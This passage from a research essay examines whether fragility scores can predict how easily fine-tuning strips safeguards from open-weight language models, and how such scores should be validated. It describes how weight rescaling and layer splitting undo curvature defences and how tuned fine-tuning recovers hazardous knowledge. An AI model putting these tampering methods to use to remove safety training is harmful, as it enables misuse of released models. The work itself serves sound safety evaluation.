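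This could prevent accidental damage, but the paper acknowledges that an informed attacker could restore the original weights by multiplying each inserted layer back into its neighbour. It also proves that a more general attack works on a broad class of such defences. This attack splits each altered layer into $k$ layers, which can reduce the largest multiplier from $M$ to $M^{1/k}$. With a multiplier of one billion on a single layer, adding three layers was enough for the model to relearn in 30 steps.

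The attack takes modest extra resources, which a state or a well-funded group would hardly notice. When the researchers altered every layer of SmolLM2-360M with a multiplier of 10 million, undoing the defence made the model about ten times larger and increased the time for each training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

SpecDef therefore shows that high curvature does not prove durability, because one simple edit can turn a model with very high curvature into an undefended one. SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning. A follow-up, *Distribution-Specific Curvature Control with Finite-Sample Guarantees for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), aims to control curvature for particular kinds of data. Rosati and colleagues describe its guarantees as holding under specified assumptions about the attack.

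*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) takes a different approach, BECON, which tries to keep the model on a plateau where harmful data produces only small gradients. Its theoretical lower bounds grow as those gradients shrink, and in its tests BECON stayed much safer than ordinary fine-tuning. But a bound that depends on gradient size applies only to the weights as released, because an attacker could enlarge some of the gradients by rescaling the weights, unless the gradients are exactly zero.

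### Proving that a safeguard will fail

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, use curvature to explain why harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals. They assume that safe behaviour is sensitive to weight changes in only a few directions, and that the first step of harmless training hardly moves the weights in those directions. The safeguard can still weaken, because the gradient turns as training proceeds and can move the weights in the sensitive directions.

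Let $\gamma$ measure how strongly this turning pushes the model into the sensitive directions, weighted by how much each direction matters. After a short training time $t$, the weighted movement is at least about $\gamma t^2/2$. The loss of safety grows with the square of that movement, so

$$\Delta u \gtrsim \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\gamma t^2}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\gamma^2 t^4}{8}.$$

Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the minimum damage by 16, which could make a gradual process look like a sudden collapse.

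This result is a lower bound on damage, not on the time an attack needs. It could prove that a model is fragile, but a low $\gamma$ would not prove that a model is durable. It also assumes that the original model is optimal for safety and that training moves the weights smoothly over a short distance. An attacker with harmful data can push along the sensitive directions from the first step, and the damage then grows sooner, with the square of training time.

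Springer and colleagues also propose an Overlap Score, which is high when fine-tuning changes the weights in sensitive directions. They tested it on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B with seven datasets. Under full-parameter training, it mostly separated the datasets that weakened safety from those that didn't. One exception was a selected set of 100 Alpaca examples, which raised Llama's harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70 on a five-point scale but whose score did not clearly stand out. Under LoRA, the score was not clearly linked to harmfulness.

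The score is presented as a way to assess risk before deployment, but its formula uses the weight changes from fine-tuning, so it can't be computed from a released model alone. It can still help an evaluator inspect a fine-tuned model before testing its answers.

Curvature may still help explain fragility. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* reports that curvature contributed more to the reversal of fine-tuning when the fine-tuning data contained a smaller share of pretraining data. The experiments used Pythia-70M, which is about a hundredth the size of the chat models in most attack tests, and the finding is about why forgetting happens and doesn't provide a guarantee.

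### The missing parts of a certificate

A simple certificate would limit how far an attacker can travel. Suppose every set of weights that meets the attacker's goal is at least a distance $R$ from the released weights, and no step in the attack family moves the weights farther than $r$. Then

$$T_{\mathcal{F}}(\theta) \ge \frac{R}{r}.$$

If $R$ is 50 and $r$ is 0.1, every attack in the family needs at least 500 steps.

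Nobody knows how to calculate a useful $R$ for a large language model, because that requires proving that no nearby set of weights is harmful. The weight-distance score can't replace $R$, because it measures the distance to only one harmful set of weights, the original model. A real attacker also doesn't have to stay within the limit on $r$. Rescaling the weights changes distances, so the certificate would have to cover rescaled versions or explicitly exclude them from the attack family.

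Rosati and colleagues similarly conclude that a certificate has to limit how much progress an attacker can make throughout training. Measurements at release can't do this alone because gradients and curvature change as training proceeds.

### Other optimisers and ordinary models

The exact result on rescaling applies to plain gradient descent, but most real attacks use AdamW or a similar optimiser. AdamW adjusts for the size of the gradients, so rescaling hardly changes how far each weight moves in a step, but it does change the size of that movement relative to the weight. Apart from the effects of a small constant in the optimiser and any gradient clipping, training the rescaled model with AdamW is equivalent to training the original with a learning rate of $\eta/\alpha$ for the queries and $\eta\alpha$ for the keys. Rescaling by 8 changes these learning rates by a factor of 8, compared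 with 64 under plain gradient descent.

This calculation shows that the effect should survive under AdamW, but not how much it matters for real attacks. SpecDef provides some related evidence, since small multipliers sometimes sped up training with adaptive optimisers. Query–key rescaling makes no difference if the attacker freezes the query and key weights and trains only other parts of the model.

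A score could still be a useful predictor despite the limit on certificates. Developers ordinarily have little reason to rescale their models, and models trained in similar ways may have similar scales. An activation score could then rank them correctly even though it misses the effect of a deliberate rescaling. Experiments are needed to show whether it does. The theory matters more when a developer has an incentive to get a good score, because distance and FRAG can improve without durability increasing.

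### Comparing models under a single attack

Rescaling also creates a problem for attack tests, because a learning rate that suits one model may be too low or too high for a model with a different internal scale. An evaluator who uses only one learning rate could then mistake a poor choice of rate for a difference in durability.

Rankings can change in this way even without deliberate rescaling. Chen and colleagues attacked versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model that had been made to forget the same material by three methods. The table gives extraction strength, so higher numbers mean the attack recovered more.

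| Learning rate | RMU | NPO | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 0.047 | 0.104 | 0.095 |
| $1\times10^{-5}$ | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 0.611 | 0.259 | 0.178 |
| $5\times10^{-5}$ | 0.358 | 0.270 | 0.207 |
| $1\times10^{-4}$ | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.129 |

RMU looks the most durable of the three at the lowest learning rate, but by far the least durable at the next one up. At the highest, all three look similar, but the attack has also damaged the models' general usefulness. The optimiser also mattered. At a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, plain gradient descent recovered nothing from the RMU model, while the Adagrad optimiser raised its extraction strength to 0.597.

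*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* reports a similar pattern for other defences. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, TAR's accuracy on hazardous biology was only 30.7% after 510 steps, but at $10^{-5}$ it passed 60% in about 66 steps. The filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* withstood 510 steps at $10^{-5}$ but failed in about 126 at $3\times10^{-5}$. A fragility score fitted to results from only one of these learning rates would partly predict how well that rate suited each model.

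## Validation needed before a score may screen models or replace attacks

How much evidence a fragility score needs depends on its use. A wrong score does more harm when a company relies on it to release a model, because the company can't recall the weights, than when a researcher relies on it and wastes an experiment.

### Four uses for a score

| Use | Cost of a wrong score | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
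| Research aid | A wasted experiment | Some link with attack results in the kind of model under study |
| Screening | Attacks on unpromising models, or the loss of a durable one | Error rates on new models, checked against strong attacks |
| Replacing some attacks | Release of a fragile model that nobody attacked | A very low rate of fragile models passing, even among models trained to score well |
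| Certificate | A false guarantee | A proof covering every attack in the stated family |

A score used as a research aid only has to give researchers ideas for good experiments. FRAG has already done this, even though it ranks many models badly, because the pruning method that Chen and colleagues built on the same idea slowed relearning.

A developer who uses a score to screen models drops the ones that fail and still attacks the rest, because a pass isn't treated as proof of durability. When a score replaces attacks, some attacks are never run, though the replacement could be narrow. For example, if a score reliably predicted LoRA results for models that had already withstood full-parameter training, an evaluator could skip the LoRA search for those models. A certificate needs a different kind of evidence, because correct predictions don't amount to a proof, however many there are, and the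 rescaling argument limits what measurements at release can prove.

### An example with 200 models

Suppose a developer has 200 candidate models, of which 10 are durable. 90% of the durable models and 20% of the fragile ones pass a screen based on a fragility score.

| | Durable | Fragile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 9 | 38 | 47 |
| Fail | 1 | 152 | 153 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

This score is useful for screening. The developer attacks 47 models instead of 200 and wrongly rejects only one durable model. At 320 fine-tuning trials per model, the number that Hossain and colleagues used, this reduces the total from 64,000 runs to 15,040. Durable models make up 19% of those that pass, compared with 5% of the original group.

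The same score could not safely replace attacks. Of the 47 models that pass, 38 are fragile, so a developer who released them all without further testing would be wrong about roughly four in five of them. Overall accuracy hides this problem. The score sorts 161 of the 200 models correctly, or about 80%, but a rule that called every model fragile would sort 190 correctly, or 95%.

To replace attacks, the score would need a far lower false-pass rate, meaning the share of fragile models that pass. Suppose the developer wants 95% of the passing models to be durable. With 9 durable models passing, the false-pass rate $f$ has to satisfy

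$$\frac{9}{9 + 190f} \ge 0.95, \qquad f \le 0.25\%.$$

That is 80 times lower than in the example. Showing it with 95% confidence would require testing about 1,200 fragile models and having none pass. No published test of a fragility score has included more than a few dozen models.

Assuming that ten of the 200 models are durable may also be optimistic, given that Hossain and colleagues broke all 21 models in their main comparison. If only two were durable, about 41 would pass, and 4% of those would be durable.

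Screening could also make the final attack results more trustworthy, since attacks miss some fragile models. Suppose they miss 5% of them. If the developer attacks all 200 models, 10 durable models and 9 or 10 fragile ones will survive, so only about half of the survivors will be durable. If the developer attacks only the 47 that passed screening, 9 durable models and about 2 fragile ones will survive, so about 83% of the survivors will be durable.

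This benefit depends on the score and the attacks making different mistakes. If whatever makes the attacks fail also produces a good score, the 9 or 10 fragile models that the attacks miss will all be among the 47, and the durable share will fall back to about half.

### A test validated against another test

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) provide a precedent for this kind of validation in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They asked whether attacks that change a model's weights or activations could reveal vulnerability to prompt attacks that nobody had thought of yet. They used eight methods to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to unlearn hazardous biology and saved eight versions from each training run, which made 65 models with TAR's public release. They ran five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks on the models and measured how far accuracy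 on WMDP's biosecurity questions rose.

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a prompt attack that it had kept secret from the other researchers. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 models.

Che and colleagues also trained simple regression models to predict the success of the best prompt attack from the results of other attacks. They tested each regression on models made with an unlearning method that was left out of its training data. Allowing tampering attacks among the four attacks used as predictors improved the fit from 0.77 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect. Tampering attacks did not consistently help predict the average success of prompt attacks.

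These results have a narrow reach. All the models came from one base model, and eight versions saved during the same training run are far from independent. Che and colleagues acknowledge this and do not treat their p-values as formal tests. With whole methods held out, the study has closer to eight test cases than 65. In a parallel experiment on refusals with nine models, fine-tuning usually beat the standard prompt attacks, but its success did not clearly correlate with theirs. Fine-tuning generally did not beat Cascade, a stronger multi-turn attack, though its success did correlate with Cascade's. Tampering results on WMDP were mostly weak predictors of results on a different set of biology questions.

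Prediction from a fragility score is also harder, because the score must predict the effect of a powerful intervention without any intervention being made. Che and colleagues used a powerful intervention, fine-tuning, to predict the effect of a weaker one, so unsurprisingly it usually gave a cautious estimate. In their data, the success rates of the prompt attacks had correlations of 0.78 to 0.97 with one another, whereas harmful full-parameter and LoRA fine-tuning behaved differently from the other attacks and often from each other. The study's method of leaving out whole defences is well suited to testing fragility scores, but its figure of 64 out of 65 does not apply to them.

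The study also suggests a baseline for any score, which is a one-step fine-tuning attack. One full-parameter training step on 64 passages of non-hazardous biology text raised WMDP accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. (Che and colleagues say that their fine-tuning attacks took at most 16 steps, although their listed settings include runs of 25 and 50.) A single step takes about as little compute as recording activations on a thousand prompts, and it measures recovery directly. If a score predicts the result of a long attack no better than a one-step attack does, the developer should run the one-step attack.

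### The result a score should predict

Most tests of fragility scores have used one attack recipe. Chen and colleagues varied the attacker's data in their main tests but always trained for one pass at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. A validation study should predict the strongest result from a family of tuned attacks $\mathcal{F}$. If $H$ is harmfulness and $C$ is general capability, that result is

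$$y(\theta) = \max_{A \in \mathcal{F}} H\big(A(\theta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C\big(A(\theta)\big) \ge 0.9\, C(\theta).$$

Evaluators have to take the maximum across attacks separately for each model. Suppose one attack breaks models 1 to 60 out of 100, and another breaks models 41 to 100. Each attack breaks 60% of the models, but an attacker who can try both will break all of them.

Strong attacks bring nearly all current models to similar levels of harmfulness, so researchers should repeat the search at several attack budgets, such as 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps, and record the smallest budget at which any attack succeeds. They can then rate a model as durable at 100 steps but fragile at 1,000, and calculate the false-pass rate at each budget.

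The measure of harm needs checking too. Hossain and colleagues measured how much tampering raised scores on StrongREJECT and on three other harmfulness tests. The StrongREJECT increases correlated with the increases on the other tests at 0.71, 0.66 and 0.54. A fragility score could therefore predict results on one test well and on another poorly. Checking it against at least two tests would show whether it predicts durability or only how one judge tends to score.

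People other than the score's designers should run the attacks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other groups have tested such defences, the best have lasted only several hundred steps.

### Models and attacks the score has not seen

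Splitting the data randomly into development and test sets would make a score look better than it is. If versions of a model from the same training run appear in both sets, the score can do well just by picking up features of that run. The test set should contain base models, defences and attacks that were not used to develop the score. Holding out one base model, defence or attack at a time shows where the score fails. For example, a score might work on a new size of Llama but not on Gemma, or predict the results of full-parameter attacks but not LoRA attacks.

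The models tested also have to cover the whole range of scores. Lee and colleagues ranked 16 models by their Geometric Fragility Score but did not fine-tune the three with the lowest scores. A developer relying on the score would trust those three most, so they are the most important ones to attack.

Evaluators have to fix everything about the score before the attacks begin, including the prompts, their format, the layers, the direction of the score and the pass mark. Otherwise chance can produce an impressive result. With 30 models, a worthless score has a 5% chance of a rank correlation stronger than about 0.36 in either direction. Trying 20 unrelated worthless formulas gives a 64% chance of finding at least one that strong. This is a concern for FRAG, whose designers compared five formulas on half of the models in their headline result.

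Even if a score passes no fragile models in a small test, its true false-pass rate could still be high. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, a study needs at least 59 fragile models, none of which pass. The models should also be reasonably independent, so eight saved versions of one model should not count as eight.

### Controls and baselines

The study should deliberately include ruined models, because a damaged model can look durable. Evaluators can make them by adding heavy noise to the weights or deleting the largest ones. They should label these models unusable before any attack and count it as a mistake if one passes.

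Models with no working safeguard are just as important to test. In Chen and colleagues' noise experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an attack with retained data lowered accuracy by 2.7 percentage points for the noisy model and 1.2 points for the pruned model. Measuring only the change during the attack would make the noisy model look more durable, although it had forgotten almost nothing. The level of harmful knowledge after the attack is a safer target.

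The same experiment shows how controls can expose a bad formula. Without FRAG's penalty for changes to weights that matter for the retained material, the noisy model would have scored about 38 and the pruned model 22 (both multiplied by 100), which reverses the correct order.

A score also has to predict durability better than information the developer already has. The baselines should include weight distance, model size, behaviour before the attack, the type of safeguard and a one-step attack. The type of safeguard alone did slightly better than FRAG. The study should first predict durability from the baselines alone, then add the score and report how much the false-pass rate improves on held-out models.

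### Gradient masking in image classifiers

Researchers studying image classifiers faced a similar choice between attacks and a score in 2018. A tiny change to an image can make a classifier mislabel it, and researchers usually measured robustness by attacking the classifier and recording the smallest change that worked. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) objected that this result depends on how good the attack is. They proposed CLEVER, a score that needs no attack and whose high values indicate a robust classifier.

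CLEVER starts from a real theorem. Let $f_c(x_0)$ be the classifier's output for the correct label of an image $x_0$ and $f_j(x_0)$ its output for another label. If the gap between them can't change faster than $L_j$ as the image changes, the label is safe for any change smaller than

$$\min_{j \neq c}\ \frac{f_c(x_0) - f_j(x_0)}{L_j}.$$

With a gap of 2 and a maximum rate of 4, the image is safe up to a distance of 0.5. Nobody can calculate $L_j$ exactly for a large network, so CLEVER estimates it from gradients at randomly chosen points near the image. Weng and colleagues reported that the scores agreed with the results of strong attacks on several large classifiers.

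A few months later, *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) gave a counterexample. It rounds each pixel value to one of many closely spaced levels before passing the image to an ordinary, fragile classifier. The rounding hardly changes the images, and the classifier is about as fragile as before. But the output is now constant except where a pixel value jumps to the next level, so nearly every sampled gradient is zero. The estimate of $L_j$ falls sharply and the score rises. In the example above, an estimate of 0.1 instead of 4 would raise the supposed safe distance from 0.5 to 20.

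This is gradient masking, in which a model is no harder to fool but gives attackers no useful gradient to follow. It had already made attack tests overstate robustness, and Goodfellow showed that it inflated the score for the same reason. Rounding errors can have the same effect by accident. Goodfellow cautioned that the score only estimates a bound on robustness and does not guarantee one, so a user who sees a good score cannot tell whether the model is hard to fool or its gradients are masked.

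*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replied that CLEVER samples many points around each image and so will probably escape a small masked region. It also extended the score to classifiers with a rounding step at the input. This extension helps when the evaluator knows the step is there, but it does not answer Goodfellow's objection that unknown causes of masking would go unnoticed.

Attack tests also performed badly, but attackers could adapt. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six completely and one partly. To get past a rounding step, they ran the classifier normally but calculated gradients as if the step were absent. One defence, which combined a new pixel encoding with training against attacks, had a reported accuracy of 80% under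 attack. Their attack cut this to 30%, below what the same kind of training achieved without the encoding.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of masking, including weak attacks that beat strong ones and attacks that don't improve with a larger budget. They said that some cases of masking don't show these signs, but other researchers began to treat a defence that showed none of the five as free of masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argued against that conclusion for the same reason in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

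The warning signs still help identify a bad attack test, and they also apply to fine-tuning. Full-parameter training can make any weight change that LoRA can. So when LoRA recovered hazardous knowledge from TAR and full-parameter attacks at the same learning rates did not, the full-parameter attacks were probably poorly tuned. An evaluator who sees such a result should keep searching for a stronger attack before counting the failures as evidence of durability.

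Athalye and colleagues recommend ending an evaluation with an adaptive attack, designed by someone who knows exactly how the finished defence works. For a fragility score, that person should also know how the score works and look for fragile models that it rates as durable. They also argue against artificial limits on the attacker's computing power, because a defence that takes ten seconds to break is not usefully more robust than one that takes one. An attack budget for a language model should likewise reflect the resources real attackers have.

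### When developers train against a score

A score's correlation with durability in existing models can vanish once developers optimise the score. The two may be correlated because the same kind of training affects both, but a developer who optimises the score will tend to find the easiest way to change it, which may not affect durability.

Suppose a high score is meant to indicate a robust model, and the score is the sum of a part that reflects durability and an unrelated part. Across ordinary models, the useful part has a standard deviation of 2 and the unrelated part 1. The correlation between score and durability is then

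$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{2^2 + 1^2}} \approx 0.89.$$

Now suppose developers find ways to raise the unrelated part, some much more than others, which adds variation with a standard deviation of 6. The correlation falls to

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{2^2 + 1^2 + 6^2}} \approx 0.31$$

even though no model has become less durable. If every developer stops as soon as a model reaches the pass mark, the scores will hardly differ and the correlation will disappear. The least durable models will also have needed the most artificial help.

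The evidence so far is mixed. Deliberately increasing weight distance in image classifiers slowed relearning, as did the pruning method related to FRAG. But in both cases the researchers designed their methods for durability, rather than looking for the easiest way to get a good score, which for weight distance would be rescaling. The language models trained to satisfy probes are less encouraging, since harmless fine-tuning undid their safety.

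A score also becomes less reliable when a developer uses it to choose among finished models. If the developer saves 100 versions of a model and releases the one with the best score, the choice partly reflects luck, so that version will usually be less durable than its score suggests.

A validation study can test for these problems directly:

1. The organisers fix the score and the pass mark, then publish the code.
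2. Several teams try to turn failing models into passing ones without losing refusals or general ability. They add the score to the training objective, search over training settings, and edit the weights in ways that leave the answers unchanged.
3. For each of these models, the organisers train a control on the same data for the same number of steps, without the score as an objective.
4. An independent group attacks both versions with the full tuned family.

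Comparing the optimised models with the controls shows how much durability came from optimising the score. If ordinary models resist 200 more fine-tuning steps for each extra point, a point gained by training should also add roughly 200 steps. The organisers should report the false-pass rate for the optimised models separately, because developers will submit models like these once the score matters.

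Keeping the prompts secret would make it harder to overfit a score based on activations, but it would not stop a developer from inflating weight distance, which is calculated without prompts.

### The case for attacks and the case for scores

A successful attack proves that a safeguard is fragile without needing validation, which no score can do. It also shows which recipe broke the safeguard, so the developer learns something about how to repair it. Cost is becoming a weaker reason to avoid running a single attack. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. For a final release, saving that money hardly justifies the risk of trusting a score.

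*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also calls for worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before an open-weight release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that a worst-case risk assessment must analyse the harm a model could do after malicious fine-tuning. However, Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of ten of the most downloaded open-weight language models released in 2025, one from each developer, and found tampering tests reported only for gpt-oss. Other developers may have run tests without publishing them.

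Casper and colleagues recommend that evaluators test safeguards against a much wider range of tampering than is now usual, including pruning, model merging and weight editing as well as fine-tuning. They also note that a test can measure the attacker's effort in tokens, steps, computing power or human work, and that existing toolkits don't deal adequately with this choice of measure or with sensitivity to training settings. They warn that without common tests, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that do well on whatever test they choose.

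Casper and colleagues also raise the best argument for scores when they ask how anyone could evaluate the thousands of models on platforms such as Hugging Face, where new ones arrive constantly and fine-tuning each one would take too much computing. At the speeds Chen and colleagues reported, scoring 10,000 one-billion-parameter models with FRAG would take about 70 hours of computing, compared with 5,000 hours for their shortest attack, not counting any search over attack settings. A platform could use a validated score to decide which models to attack first.

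Scores could also give developers early warning during training. False alarms would be a minor problem, because the developer could check each one with a short attack. Not having to train on harmful data matters most to a university group without secure computers, or to a company whose lawyers won't let staff handle biological weapons data.

Casper and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows which attack settings are necessary and which are redundant. A large study that recorded the results of every attack on every model would help answer that question and provide data for validating fragility scores.

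Lee and colleagues warn that attackers could use a score to pick the easiest targets. This risk seems minor while attacks are so cheap and succeed against almost every open-weight model.

### What existing scores have shown

The table compares four scores against the main requirements. The entries for weight distance cover tests on language models unless otherwise noted. "No" means the published papers report no such test.

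| Requirement | VISAGE | Weight distance | FRAG | Geometric Fragility Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks use harmful or forgotten data | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Target is the strongest of a tuned attack family | No | No | No | No |
| Formula fixed before the test | Not stated | Yes | Only for some models | Not stated |
| Whole defences held out | No | Yes | No | No |
| Ruined models as controls | No | Yes, and it failed | Yes | No |
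| Comparison with simple baselines | No | No | Weight distance only | No |
| False-pass rate | No | No | No | No |
| Models trained to score well | No | In image classifiers | A related method | No |

Weight distance meets the most requirements because Siddiqui and colleagues proposed it for image classifiers and Chen and colleagues later tested it on language models and new unlearning methods. It predicted relearning only weakly in that test. Scores tested only by their designers may lose as much predictive power when another group tests them.

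A better test could begin without training any new models. Che and colleagues have released 64 of their unlearned models, and the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct is public, so anyone can compute weight distance and FRAG for all 64. The existing attack results would give a first estimate of the false-pass rate, and researchers could hold out each of the eight unlearning methods in turn. They would still have to tune the attacks for each model. They would also have to add other base models, since a score that worked on this collection might depend on something specific to one version of Llama.
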